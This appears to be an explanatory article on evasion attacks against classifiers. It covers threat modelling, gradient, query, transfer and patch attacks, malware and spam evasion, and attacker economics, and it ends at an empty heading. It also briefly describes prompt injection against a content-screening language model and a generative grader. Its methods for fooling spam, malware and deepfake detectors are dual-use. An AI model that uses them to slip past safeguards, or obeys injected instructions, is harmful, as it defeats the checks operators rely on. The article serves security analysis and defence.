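# Evasion attacks on classifiers: when fooling a model is a real threat and when the risk can be accepted

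## What an evasion attack is and when it counts as a risk

In an evasion attack, someone crafts an input that an artificial-intelligence model will judge wrongly, without changing the model or its training data. For example, a spammer might reword an advertisement until it passes an email filter, or a prankster might put stickers on a road sign to make a driverless car misread it. Researchers in adversarial machine learning, the field that studies attacks on models that learn from data, have fooled models that process images, text, sound and video, and models that detect malicious software. But how much a particular system's owner should spend on preventing such attacks depends largely on whether anyone will try to attack it.

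### How a classifier reaches a decision

The usual target of an evasion attack is a classifier, a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam or not spam. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes between a model's training stage and its deployment stage. During training, engineers feed an algorithm many examples labeled with the correct category, and the algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model's errors on those examples are small. During deployment, the model receives new, unlabeled inputs.

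A typical classifier computes a score for each new input, often a number between 0 and 1, and compares it with a threshold. The operator, which is the organisation that runs the model and decides how to protect it, chooses the threshold. If an email *x* has score *s*(*x*) and the threshold is *t*, the filter sends the email to the junk folder when *s*(*x*) ≥ *t* and delivers it otherwise. With *t* at 0.8, an email that scores 0.83 goes to the junk folder and one that scores 0.79 is delivered. The inputs that score exactly *t* form the decision boundary, and an email just on the junk side of this boundary needs only a small change to be delivered.

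This kind of classifier can send a legitimate email to the junk folder, which is a false positive, or let spam into the inbox, which is a false negative. ("Positive" means only that the classifier reports finding what it looks for.) Lowering the threshold catches more spam but also junks more legitimate email. Suppose that 1,000 emails arrive, 200 of them spam, and that at a threshold of 0.8 the filter catches 180 of the 200 and junks 4 legitimate messages. At 0.6 it might catch 192 and junk 24. The lower threshold would stop 12 more pieces of spam and hide 20 more legitimate emails, and no fact about the model determines whether that is better for users. *Input threats*, a chapter of the AI Exchange (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project's open guide to AI security), recommends running detectors of unusual input on normal use and setting the threshold where the false positive rate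 is still acceptable.

Error counts like these describe ordinary traffic, from senders who are not trying to evade the filter. An evader, meaning whoever crafts the input, starts from an email *x* with *s*(*x*) ≥ *t* and looks for a second email *x*′ that does the same job for the sender and has *s*(*x*′) < *t*. The score condition alone is trivial, since a blank email will pass almost any filter. When evasion is hard, it is because *x*′ must still sell the pills. An operator cannot infer the chance of success from the filter's accuracy, because a model that classifies nearly all normal data correctly can still misclassify every message from one patient evader.

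### Evasion, poisoning and prompt injection

Security writers call the crafted input an adversarial example. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, repeats the standard illustration from the early literature, in which a change too faint for a person to notice switches a model's answer from "panda" to "gibbon". An attack is targeted if the evader wants a particular wrong answer and untargeted if any wrong answer will do. This distinction disappears when there are only two categories, because there is only one wrong answer. The change can also be visible. A spammer does not need to hide the added words from the recipient, as long as the recipient still reads the offer.

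Poisoning happens earlier than evasion. The attacker inserts or alters examples in the training data so that the model learns incorrect patterns. For example, a spammer could poison a filter by getting hundreds of advertisements labelled "not spam" into its training set. Poisoning requires access to the data before training, whereas evasion requires only the ability to submit an input to the finished model. Backdoor attacks combine the two. The attacker first uses corrupted examples to train the model to respond to a hidden trigger, then later submits an input that contains the trigger. OWASP lists the second step as a type of evasion. If evasion is defined as leaving the training data alone, backdoors belong with poisoning, and the sensible defence is to protect the data.

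Prompt injection is harder to distinguish from evasion. It works on generative models, mainly language models, which accept instructions in ordinary language. The attacker puts instructions into the input, and the model follows them instead of the operator's. OWASP distinguishes the two attacks by whether the attacker's input works as data or as instructions. If someone changes a few words of an abusive post so that a language model screening a forum lets it through, that is evasion, because the model performed its task but misclassified the post. If they instead add a sentence telling the model to approve the post, that is prompt injection.

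The distinction between evasion and prompt injection matters because operators increasingly face both in one system. A generative judge is a generative model, usually a language model, used to grade, screen or approve content. It classifies inputs, but it can also follow instructions contained in them. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by type of system, with evasion under predictive AI and prompt injection under generative AI, though they note that generative models also perform predictive tasks such as judging the sentiment of a text. An operator who looked up a generative judge only under "generative" would find no entry for evasion. Kiribuchi and colleagues sort attacks by technique instead, which suits generative judges better. Even so, some inputs are hard to sort. For example, a line in an essay telling the grader that the essay is excellent is not a command, but it is hardly plain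 data either.

### From threat to risk

A threat is something that could happen, and its risk combines how likely it is with how much harm it would do. Operators can seldom rule out evasion as a threat on technical grounds because, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, nobody has security proofs for the widely used learning algorithms like those for some cryptographic methods. Replacing machine learning with hand-written rules doesn't help much, since people find loopholes in those too.

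Threat modelling is the work of deciding which possible attacks are real risks. It produces a threat model, which states what the evader wants, knows and can change. OWASP's *AI Security Overview*, the opening chapter of the AI Exchange, bases the process on three questions. Which threats apply in theory? How could they realistically happen? What would the impact be? Answering them should rule out most threats, as two of OWASP's examples show. In the first, an attack reconstructs a model's training data from its answers, which does no harm if the data are not sensitive. In the second, a language model reads untrusted documents, so hidden instructions could manipulate it, but the operator is only worried about a leak of company secrets. If the system cannot send anything out, the manipulation cannot cause a leak. In both cases the operator can leave a real weakness unfixed.

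The operator then ranks the remaining threats by estimated likelihood and impact, often on a grid with those two axes. A frequent nuisance and a rare disaster can rank close together. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend how much risk to tolerate because this is "highly contextual", and OWASP offers a procedure but leaves the cut-off to the organisation.

What remains is to decide what to do about each risk, and risk managers recognise four treatments:

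- To mitigate is to adopt controls that lower the likelihood or the impact. A bank might cap the number of transactions that a customer can try in an hour, or have a clerk check the large ones.
- To transfer is to shift the loss to another party, through insurance or by outsourcing the function.
- To avoid is to drop the plan that creates the risk, for instance by not letting a model decide the matter at all.
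- To accept is to bear the possible loss without further measures, preferably as a recorded decision with a name attached.

OWASP also places transfer learning and federated learning under the second treatment, which looks like a mistake. Both are ways of training a model, and neither moves the loss from a successful evasion to anyone else. OWASP also says to accept a risk only when treating it would cost more than the potential impact, but this rule should account for likelihood too. Suppose an operator expects a $1 million loss once in ten thousand years, or $100 a year on average. A control that costs $5,000 a year is far cheaper than the impact but still a waste of money, unless the loss would ruin the operator.

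Controls seldom remove a risk completely. Someone has to transfer, avoid or accept what remains, which is called the residual risk. According to OWASP, a system is secure enough once the operator can do one of these for every risk it has identified, either straight away or after controls have reduced the risk.

### The spammer and the patient

OWASP begins its risk analysis for evasion by asking whether the model, predictive or generative, performs a classification task such as spam or fraud detection. If it does, the operator should consider that a user may try to fool it "using data (not instructions)". OWASP adds that the risk may be acceptable, depending on what an attacker could gain by misleading the model. It suggests fame, an employee's grudge or a competitor's interest as possible motives, then works through two cases.

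The first is spam. A spammer can add certain words to an email so that the filter fails to recognise it and delivers the advertisement. The spammer profits from this false negative and writes every word of the input, and so has both the motive and the means to attack.

In the second case, a model diagnoses a skin disease from a photograph of the patient's skin. The patient gains nothing from a wrong answer, which would lead to the wrong treatment or none. OWASP adds that the patient typically can't control the input either, except by painting the skin. This point is weaker, because a patient who takes the picture at home and uploads it can alter the file as easily as a spammer can alter a sentence. The argument that evasion is unlikely therefore depends almost entirely on the patient's lack of motive.

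A motive can also appear where there was none. Suppose the patient blames a restaurant's food for the rash and can claim compensation if the diagnosis supports this. The patient can now make money from a false positive, although the model, the camera and the ease of fooling the model are unchanged. No laboratory test of the model could therefore have shown the operator whether patients had a motive to fool it. A decision to accept the risk also holds only for the use the operator had in mind. A clinic that shows the result only to the patient may reasonably accept the risk of evasion, but an insurer that later starts settling claims with the same software cannot rely on the clinic's decision. Such a change in use calls for repeating the analysis, as OWASP instructs when circumstances change.

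The two cases are illustrations, and OWASP gives no incident counts for them. Both cover only the person who supplies the input, although OWASP's own list of motives includes those of employees and competitors, who might tamper with someone else's picture. A model can also misread an honest patient's unaltered photograph, so an operator who accepts the risk of evasion still has to deal with ordinary error, which OWASP treats as an engineering problem rather than a security problem.

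OWASP concludes that whether a theoretical threat is a real one depends on context. The operator may accept some threats as they stand, depending on their probability, their impact and the organisation's policies. For the others, the level of risk determines how strong the controls should be. In OWASP's example, which concerns poisoning, training data need a high level of protection if a group of attackers could profit substantially from corrupting them. The same reasoning applies to evasion, and controls can also be too strong for the risk. Many are expensive, and some make the model less accurate on normal inputs, so an operator who defends the skin classifier as if every patient were attempting fraud may give honest patients worse diagnoses.

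To judge where a classifier falls between the examples of the spam filter and the skin photograph, an operator has to answer five questions. Who gains from a wrong answer, and from which of the two errors? Who controls the input, and how much can they change it before it stops serving their purpose? How much skill, time and risk of discovery does the attack involve, compared with simpler ways of getting the same result? What does a wrong answer do? It might put one advertisement in an inbox or, in an OWASP example, close a watertight door on a ship. Finally, how much is protection worth, given its price, the loss in ordinary performance and the share of attacks that will still succeed?

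## How a crafted input gets a wrong answer out of a classifier

The easiest classifier to fool is one that adds up points. Suppose a spam filter gives every word a weight, adds up the weights in each message, and sends the message to junk if the total is 5 or more. An advertisement contains three suspicious words that weigh 2.5, 2.0 and 1.8, so it scores 6.3 and goes to junk. The spammer keeps all three and adds a line below the offer, perhaps about a meeting on Thursday, with three harmless words that weigh −0.6, −0.5 and −0.4. The score falls to 4.8, and the filter delivers the message with the offer unchanged.

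A person who read that line would still see that the text above it was selling pills. But when a classifier sums the evidence, signs that a message is legitimate cancel signs that it is spam, and the spammer can keep adding signs of legitimacy.

### Good words

Many early spam filters worked this way. A naive Bayes filter, the most popular kind in the mid-2000s, derives the weight of a word from how often it occurs in each type of email:

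weight = log [ P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate) ]

Here P(word | spam) is the share of spam messages that contain the word. A word that occurs in 1% of spam and 2% of legitimate email has a weight of log 0.5, or about −0.69. The filter is "naive" because it treats the words in a message as independent of one another, which lets it add their weights.

Spammers were already padding their messages with innocent words, and researchers had begun to study the practice. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek (2005) measured how well it works. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate, then tested both on 10,000 later messages to other users. Both filters add up weights, but in the maximum entropy filter the weights are set to separate the two kinds of training email as well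 as possible. Lowd and Meek set both thresholds so that 10% of legitimate email went to junk, a high rate they attributed partly to users' labelling mistakes. Then they estimated how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam delivered.

In the first experiments, the spammer had no access to the filter and had to guess which words to add. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so many spammers had already tried them. The most common words in news reports, conversation or online discussions did help, but the spammer needed between 845 and 2,110 of them, which made the message long. The best guesses were words common in ordinary English but rare in a public archive of spam. With the best source of English for each filter, 112 such words were enough against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy.

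A spammer with an email account behind the filter can do better by sending test messages and checking where they land. In Lowd and Meek's procedure, the spammer starts with one message that the filter delivers and one that it junks. The spammer changes the delivered message one word at a time, removing its words and adding words from the junked message, until the filter junks it. The resulting message lies just on the junk side of the decision boundary, so adding almost any word with a negative weight will get it delivered. The spammer adds each dictionary word to it in turn and records those that work. A longer version also ranks these words by strength, testing them against suspicious words of different weights.

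| How the spammer finds the words | Naive Bayes: words added | Naive Bayes: test messages | Maximum entropy: words added | Maximum entropy: test messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing from public text | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| Taking the first good words found | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Searching for the strongest words | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

On ordinary email, the maximum entropy filter let through 31% less spam than the other filter. Yet adding nine words was enough to get half of its blocked spam delivered. Training had given some words very large positive or negative weights, and spammers look for words with large negative weights. An operator who compared the two filters only on accuracy would have chosen the one that was easier to evade.

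The spammer needs to find the list only once, so sending tens of thousands of test messages can be worthwhile. Lowd and Meek reckoned that 100,000 would be a reasonable number to send to get 10 million advertisements delivered, while even 10,000 might be too many if the filter guarded only 1,000 accounts. When they retrained the filters on messages that contained the added words, both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack. They reused the same word lists after retraining, though, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly a spammer could find a new one.

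In *Adversarial Learning*, published the same year, Lowd and Meek assigned a penalty to each change in the input and gave efficient algorithms for learning enough about a linear classifier (one that adds up weights) to attack it without reconstructing all of it.

Newer text classifiers interpret words in context instead of giving each one a fixed weight. In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) trained one such classifier, the small language model DistilBERT, to recognise spam among text messages. It classified 98.75% of test messages correctly. They then edited a few spam messages by swapping letters for digits ("netw0rk cust0mer"), inserting stray spaces and appending a polite closing phrase. The model's classification did not change for any of them. This is weak evidence that the model resists evasion, because they chose the edits in advance and never searched for ones that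 worked. It does suggest that a spammer who reuses tricks from 2005 without checking the results would gain little.

### Many tiny changes to an image

An evader can adjust far more in an image than in an email. A common input size for image classifiers is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers, usually scaled between 0 and 1. Researchers often allow the evader to change each number by at most 8/255, which is 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. A person would find a change that small hard to notice.

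Suppose for the moment that the classifier is linear, like the spam filter, and that its weights have an average size of 0.001. Changing one number by 8/255 shifts the score by about 0.00003, which is nothing. But the evader can change all of them, raising each number whose weight has the desired sign and lowering the others, so that every change pushes the score the same way. The total shift is

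150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 4.7

With a threshold of 5, that could take an image from a confident detection to a score near zero. Random noise of the same strength has very little effect, because about half the changes raise the score and half lower it. If all the weights are the same size, the net change is typically around 0.012, nearly 400 times smaller than the change from the crafted input. This is why a classifier can handle grainy photographs well and still fail on an altered image that looks cleaner than any of them.

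Neural networks, which do most image classification, are not linear. For small changes around a given image, however, their output behaves approximately as if they were, and the evader can calculate the weights that apply there. The calculation uses the loss, written L, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is. Whereas training lowers the loss by adjusting the model, the evader raises it by adjusting the image. The gradient ∇L lists, for each number in the image, how fast the loss rises as that number increases. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, uses only the sign of each entry:

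x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here x is the original image, x′ is the altered one, and ε is the largest change allowed to any number. The evader adds ε to each number where the gradient is positive and subtracts ε where it is negative. To get a particular wrong answer, the evader instead calculates the loss for that answer and moves every number in the direction that reduces that loss.

The approximation gets worse further from the original image, so a direction that was right at the start may be wrong by the time every number has moved by ε. Projected gradient descent deals with this by taking many small steps of size α and recalculating the gradient after each:

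xₜ₊₁ = clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)) )

The clip operation moves any number that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit. The final image therefore satisfies the same constraint as before, but the evader has adjusted the direction of the changes many times.

Hummel and colleagues compared the two methods on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The repeated attack took 20 steps of 0.01 from a random starting point. Before any attack, the network classified 98.63% of the digits correctly.

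| Largest change allowed (ε) | Correct after one step | Correct after repeated steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 97.7% | 97.6% |
| 0.05 | 95.0% | 93.9% |
| 0.10 | 84.6% | 75.1% |
| 0.15 | 60.2% | 32.5% |
| 0.30 | 1.7% | 0.4% |

These percentages are robust accuracies, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack within a stated limit. At a limit of 8/255, about 0.03, the digit reader loses little accuracy, probably in part because the digit images have only 784 pixels, so there are far fewer small changes to add up. A limit of 0.15 allows changes of 38 brightness steps, which a person would see as grey speckle, although the digit stays readable. In one example, the network read a 7 correctly with 99.9% confidence, but after a single-step attack at this limit it read the same digit as a 1 with 71% confidence.

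Measured robust accuracy also depends on how good the attack was. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks under equal conditions and found that only a few came close to the best results. Two implementations of the same attack could differ considerably, and some contained programming errors. A supplier who tests a model with a poor implementation will report a higher robust accuracy than the model would have against a competent evader. *AttackBench* also distinguishes attacks that do as much damage as possible within a fixed limit, ε, from attacks that look for the smallest change that works. The size of the smallest change is often more informative for an operator, because a real evader isn't bound by a preset ε.

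### Searching by query

Calculating a gradient requires the model's parameters. An attack that uses them is called a white-box attack, and outsiders can rarely mount one unless the operator uses a model that anyone can download. In a black-box attack, the evader sees at most the model's outputs.

If the model returns a score, the evader can estimate the gradient without access to the model's internals. The evader submits an image, changes one number slightly, submits it again and divides the difference in score by the size of the change. Doing this for all 150,528 numbers in the image would take about that many queries per step, so practical query attacks measure less. SimBA, a standard method, tries a fixed-size change in one direction at a time and keeps it if the score moves the right way. The Square Attack does the same with randomly placed squares of colour. *How stealthy is stealthy?*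 (Panebianco, D'Onghia et al., 2025) introduces ECLIPSE, which estimates the gradient at a sample of pixels and blurs the result, on the assumption that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients. ECLIPSE also uses a second model on the evader's own computer to work out which parts of the image matter.

Many services return only a category, which tells the evader much less than a score would. The evader must first find the decision boundary, as Lowd and Meek's spammer did, and then look for changes that cross it. That spammer saw only whether each test message had reached the inbox.

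OWASP estimates that an evader who knows nothing about the model needs thousands of queries, and that one who knows everything typically needs a tenth as many. It offers these as rough planning figures and cites no measurements. Lowd and Meek's counts, from about 3,000 to 69,000, suggest that "thousands" can be an underestimate. Their spammer could reuse the resulting word list in millions of messages, whereas a search that alters one image usually has to start again for the next. Panebianco and colleagues allowed the Square Attack up to 10,000 rounds per image, and it still failed on 13 of 150 images. A long series of nearly identical submissions is also easy to notice, and an operator can slow it down with a rate limit, which caps the number of queries per user.

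### Attacking a similar model instead

In a transfer attack, the evader obtains or trains a surrogate, a model that does a similar job to the target and whose internals the evader can read. The evader runs a gradient attack on the surrogate until it gives the wrong answer, then submits the finished input to the target. According to OWASP, preparing the input requires no queries to the target, so a rate limit does not affect this step. The attack can work because models trained for the same task tend to have similar decision boundaries. Sometimes the surrogate is the target model itself, because the operator's supplier also sells it or gives it away, and the attack is then as reliable as a white-box attack.

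Early experiments made transfer look easier than it usually is, because researchers trained the surrogate and the target on the same data. In *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) considered an evader who doesn't have the target's training data, isn't sure which categories the target uses, and gets only one attempt. They trained pairs of image classifiers that shared anywhere from none to all of their training images, and varied how many categories each pair shared. Both models in a pair had the same architecture (arrangement of layers), which favoured the evader.

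Sharing less data often reduced the attack's success considerably, but the effect varied between image sets. On two sets with 100 categories each, the correlation between shared data and success was above 0.8. It was 0.32 on a set of clothing images and −0.43 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, where the evader tended to do better with less of the target's data. Richards and colleagues had no explanation for this reversal. They also found that results on the 100-category sets varied more between runs when few categories were shared, so an evader with only one attempt cannot count on the average result.

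They removed much of this uncertainty by hiding randomly chosen categories from the surrogate during the attack and averaging the resulting changes. The evader then relies less on categories that the target may not have. Success then depended mainly on how much data the two models shared, and testing with no shared data gave a usable lower estimate of success. An operator can run the same test to find out what a badly informed evader could achieve.

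Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, also varied the architecture. They built three simple tasks, such as telling cats from dogs, and collected the pictures for each task once through Bing and once through Google, so that one set could stand for the evader's data and the other for the target's. They varied the proportion of the two categories in the training data too, since an evader is unlikely to know it. Across 13,000 tests, a mismatch between evader and target in data source, architecture or category proportions made the attacks noticeably less successful.

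More recent measurements also show that the choice of surrogate matters a great deal. The 2026 benchmark *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* reports results for a basic attack that researchers prepared on four image networks at once. The attack succeeded 99% to 100% of the time on those four networks, and 32% to 68% of the time on four others built wholly or partly on the newer transformer design.

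The largest recent comparison concerns deepfake detectors, which distinguish authentic pictures of people from manipulated ones. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, trained 60 detectors that differed in architecture, initial training data and the kinds of fakes they learned to detect. They altered 2,000 fakes to fool each detector in turn, within the limit of 8/255, and tried every altered picture on all the other detectors. An attack succeeded if a detector that had caught the original fake accepted the altered one as authentic. The average success rate was 7.21% with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, and 19.52% with a method that optimises the picture to keep fooling detectors after small rotations, shifts and added noise.

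Success rates varied widely between the pairs behind these averages. Using the target's exact architecture raised success by about 22 percentage points under AutoAttack. Under the other method, sharing the target's initial training added 21 points and sharing its training fakes added 19. Mamede and colleagues then calculated how often at least one altered version of a fake would get through if the evader had many surrogates and both methods. The rate was 64.48%, even without any surrogate that had the target's architecture or had trained on all of its fakes.

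The gap between 7% and 64% comes largely from the number of attempts. The higher figure is the share of fakes for which at least one of 60 or 80 altered versions worked. An evader who can repeatedly upload versions of the same picture under different accounts might approach that rate, but one who gets a single upload and cannot tell in advance which version will work is much closer to the averages. Before using either number, an operator has to know how many attempts an evader can make.

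### Visible patches

The attacks on images described so far spread faint changes over the whole picture. An evader can instead change only one area, as strongly as necessary. This area is called an adversarial patch, and it might look like a sticker with an odd pattern. The evader optimises only the pixel values inside the patch, and can do so over many pictures and positions so that the same patch works in more than one scene.

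OWASP estimates that a patch attack takes tens of queries, but doesn't explain the figure. It would fit a patch that the evader has already designed on a surrogate model and only needs to try in a few positions. Designing one from scratch by querying the target would probably take far more queries. A patch suits physical objects because a person can stick it on a road sign but can't adjust every pixel that a passing car's camera will record. However, people can see a patch, and detectors of unusual input are more likely to flag it than faint noise.

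### The altered input still has to work

Laboratory attacks usually may not change any number in the input by more than a limit, ε. A real attacker instead needs the altered input to still do its job. A spammer's message has to sell something, and a malicious program's author needs it to run. The limit ε is often a poor proxy for this requirement. It rules out visible changes that a spammer could make, and it allows changes that break a program, since a single wrong byte can stop the whole file from running.

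Demetrio, Biggio and Roli (2022), in *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning*, propose a formula that takes this into account. The usual attack looks for a set of small numbers δ to add to the input x. They replace the sum x + δ with a function h(x; δ) that can make only changes which keep the input working:

maximise L( h(x; δ) ) subject to g(δ) ≤ ε

The settings δ now determine which permitted changes to make and how strongly, and g measures their size in whatever unit suits the application, such as words or bytes. For a Windows program, the permitted changes include adding data after the end of the file and overwriting a section kept only for compatibility with an older operating system. Neither affects what the program does, but a detector that reads the whole file will process the new content. Other methods rewrite the program's instructions or structure and risk breaking it, so the evader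 has to run each new version on an isolated test machine to check that it still works. This slows every attempt, although Demetrio and colleagues report that some of their altered files also got past commercial products.

Attackers have more freedom to alter an email, because a reader will recognise "vi@gra" at once and will probably ignore a paragraph of unrelated text at the bottom. A filter could easily detect a bare list of unconnected words, but Lowd and Meek pointed out that a spammer could search the internet for ordinary paragraphs rich in words the filter associates with legitimate email. Adding nine words does the spammer no harm, but if it takes two thousand to get past the filter, recipients may lose patience before they find the offer.

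An altered image may also fail because other software often processes it before it reaches the classifier. Websites commonly compress uploaded pictures into the JPEG format, which discards fine detail and so can remove the evader's faint changes. Panebianco and colleagues tested four query attacks against this compression. They altered photographs of cats, 150 for each attack, so that a classifier would label them dogs, and then compressed the results. They counted a picture as surviving if the classifier's confidence in "dog" fell by less than 0.05. By this measure, 18.67% of the ECLIPSE pictures survived, 15.33% of the Square Attack pictures, 2% of the SimBA pictures and 1.33% of those from SimBA-DCT, a variant that alters broad patterns of light and dark instead of single pixels.

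The figures are so low partly because the attack stops early. ECLIPSE, for instance, stops as soon as confidence in the wrong answer exceeds 0.5, so even a small loss of confidence can undo the attack. An evader who expected compression could continue past that point to build a margin, though this would take more queries and probably make the changes easier to see. Most of the ECLIPSE pictures, 89%, lost less than 0.3 in confidence, so with a moderate margin many of them would still have fooled the classifier.

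Panebianco and colleagues also tested whether an automatic detector and 127 survey participants could recognise the altered pictures. The older methods each failed at least one of the three tests. People found SimBA-DCT's changes hard to see, but almost none of them survived compression. The Square Attack needed relatively few queries and coped better with compression, but people could see its squares, and the detector separated its pictures from normal ones almost perfectly. ECLIPSE, their own method, had the best balance, and the detector did no better than chance against it. These results come from one classifier and one pair of animals, so the percentages may not carry over to other systems. The trade-off probably does, since coarser changes survive processing better but are easier to notice, though this matters less if nobody looks at the picture.

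Besides compression, a sticker on a road sign has to withstand changes in distance, angle and light, as well as camera noise. An evader can prepare for this by optimising the average result over many random distortions instead of the result for one perfect picture, a technique known as expectation over transformation. Mamede and colleagues used it in the more successful of their two methods, with rotations of up to 3 degrees and shifts of up to 3% of the image, and they also required a margin beyond the decision boundary. An attack on a sign that a car approaches from 50 metres away would need to allow for a much wider range of distortions, and a pattern that works under all of them usually has to be larger or more conspicuous.

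Ordinary image edits can also fool a classifier, and they require no surrogate and no knowledge of the model. Alecci and colleagues tested six such edits alongside the gradient attacks and found that obscuring parts of the picture's detail was an effective way to fool the target. They also mention earlier research on social networks, where users got pornographic pictures past automatic detectors by applying simple image filters. The filtered pictures looked different from the originals, but they only had to be clear enough for the people who wanted to see them.

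## Who gains from a wrong answer, and whether evasion is their cheapest route

Someone who wants a wrong answer from a classifier will usually get it the easiest way they can. For example, the people who used ordinary image filters to get pornographic pictures past a social network's detectors had no reason to calculate gradients. Someone who wants money or revenge may not need a wrong answer at all. To judge whether evasion is likely, an operator can estimate what the evader would gain from an attempt and compare that with the alternatives.

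### What an attempt is worth

Let *q* be the chance that a crafted input works, *G* the evader's gain if it does, *C* the cost of preparing and submitting it, *r* the chance of being caught and *F* the penalty. The expected payoff of an attempt is

q·G − C − r·F

Evasion pays when this is above zero and also above the payoff of the best other route to the same end.

A patient who blames a restaurant for a rash can claim compensation if the diagnostic software's diagnosis supports the claim. In this example, whose figures are all invented, the claim is worth $20,000. An edited photograph costs $500 to prepare and has a 30% chance of producing the diagnosis the patient needs. The insurer catches one such fraud in five, and a claimant who is caught loses $25,000 in fines and legal costs.

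0.3 × $20,000 − $500 − 0.2 × $25,000 = $500

The attempt is barely worth making, since its expected payoff would fall to zero if the chance of being caught rose from 20% to 22%. The claimant may also have a better option. If forging a doctor's letter has an expected payoff of $1,000 after its own costs and risks, the claimant would gain more from the forgery, and hardening the model would save the insurer nothing.

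If the insurer starts telephoning doctors to confirm their letters, and the payoff of a forgery falls to $200, the edited photograph becomes the claimant's best option, even though the model hasn't changed. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue that most companies don't currently need hardened models. But they warn that if a company improves only its ordinary security and its models' accuracy, attacking a model will eventually become the easiest way in.

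The terms of the formula also depend on each other. More attempts raise the chance that one of them works, but they also cost more and make discovery more likely, especially if the operator bans an account after its first bad upload. A spammer can spread the cost of one list of good words over millions of messages, while the claimant has one rash and one claim, so the whole cost falls on a single attempt.

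### A game between a filter and a spammer

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues worked out an early version of this calculation in *Adversarial Classification* (2004). In their model, every change to an email costs the spammer something, and delivery brings a fixed gain. The spammer finds the cheapest set of changes that will get the email past the filter and makes them only if they cost less than the gain. Because the spammer knows the filter exactly, *q* is 1. With no extra penalty for tampering either, the payoff condition simplifies to *G* > *C*.

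The filter can use the same calculation in reverse. When an email *x*′ arrives, the filter works out which spam messages the spammer would have disguised as *x*′, and adds up how common those messages are:

P′(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over every x that the spammer would send as x′

Here P is the probability of a message before tampering and P′ is the probability afterwards. The sum includes *x*′ itself if the spammer would have sent it unaltered. Suppose adding two harmless words to a common advertisement just gets it past the ordinary filter. The new filter treats the resulting email as probable spam, even though the ordinary filter gives it a low score. It does not treat an email this way if a spammer could have produced it only through fifty burdensome changes, because no spammer would have found them worth making.

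Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages sent to the same list. The spammer gained 20 points for each spam message delivered and lost 1 point for each word added to it, so the spammer could add about 20 words before the losses cancelled the gain. Dalvi and colleagues counted marking a legitimate email as spam as ten times as bad as delivering a spam message.

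| Spammer's changes | Spam missed by an ordinary filter (of 481) | Spam missed by a filter that expects the changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | – |
| Adding words | 481 | 93 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The new filter handled added words better and junked no legitimate messages, while the ordinary filter had junked two. The new one could be more lenient with emails that looked like undisguised spam, since a spammer would rarely send one.

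These results depend on each side knowing the other's costs and gains. Dalvi and colleagues admitted this was unlikely in practice, though they thought both sides could make rough guesses. Lowd and Meek called it unrealistic to assume that the attacker knows the filter perfectly. The defender may also misjudge the attacker. If the defender assumes that spammers can make at most 20 word changes to a message and they can make 40, the filter will probably miss some disguises that need more than 20.

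Dalvi and colleagues also let the spammers and the filter keep adapting to each other. In the version where spammers added words to their messages, the two never reached a stable state. Once spammers used a harmless word heavily, the filter began to count it as a sign of spam. The spammers then stopped using the word until it looked harmless again, and went back to it. The filter's performance alternated between two levels, so a success rate measured in one round would have been wrong for the next.

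### What the evader is free to change

Each change counted against the spammers in this model, but they didn't have to hide any. Much of the research on images assumes instead that the evader starts with a given picture and may alter it only slightly. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues asked whether anyone attacking a real product would face that restriction. They examined papers that proposed defences against small changes and gave security as the reason.

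To compare possible attacks, they asked whether each is targeted, how much the evader knows about the model, and who moves first. The order matters because an operator who has already seen the evader's inputs can train a model on them. The most useful distinctions they drew concern what the evader may submit.

| What the evader may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| Anything | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |
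| Anything with the required content | A spammer sends an advertisement |
| Anything that looks normal to an onlooker | People banned from a building disguise themselves to pass a camera and guards |
| A given item, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirate streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector |
| A given item, changed so that nobody can tell it from the original | No compelling example found |

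An evader can have a lot of freedom even with a fixed starting point. Pirates showing the boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers will put up with this to watch the fight. Gilmer and colleagues found cases where a fainter change would help by making the attack easier to deny or slower to discover, but none where the evader needed the change to be imperceptible. An evader who fails with an invisible change can try a visible one or start from another picture.

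Someone who posts a deepfake photograph usually wants people to believe it, so it has to pass for a real photograph even after it is altered to evade a detector. The attacker can still make many changes that would be obvious beside the unaltered fake, because viewers have never seen that version.

The finding dates from 2018, and Gilmer and colleagues accepted that a realistic case might appear later. In a later talk, *Adversarial attacks that matter*, Carlini judged attack research by whether it had new ideas, attacked a real system and used a realistic threat model. Attacks on ad blockers met all three conditions. A website's owner writes the page and earns money from each advertisement the blocker misses. The advertisement must still be visible and attractive to readers, but here too they have no original to compare it with.

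### Knocking over the stop sign

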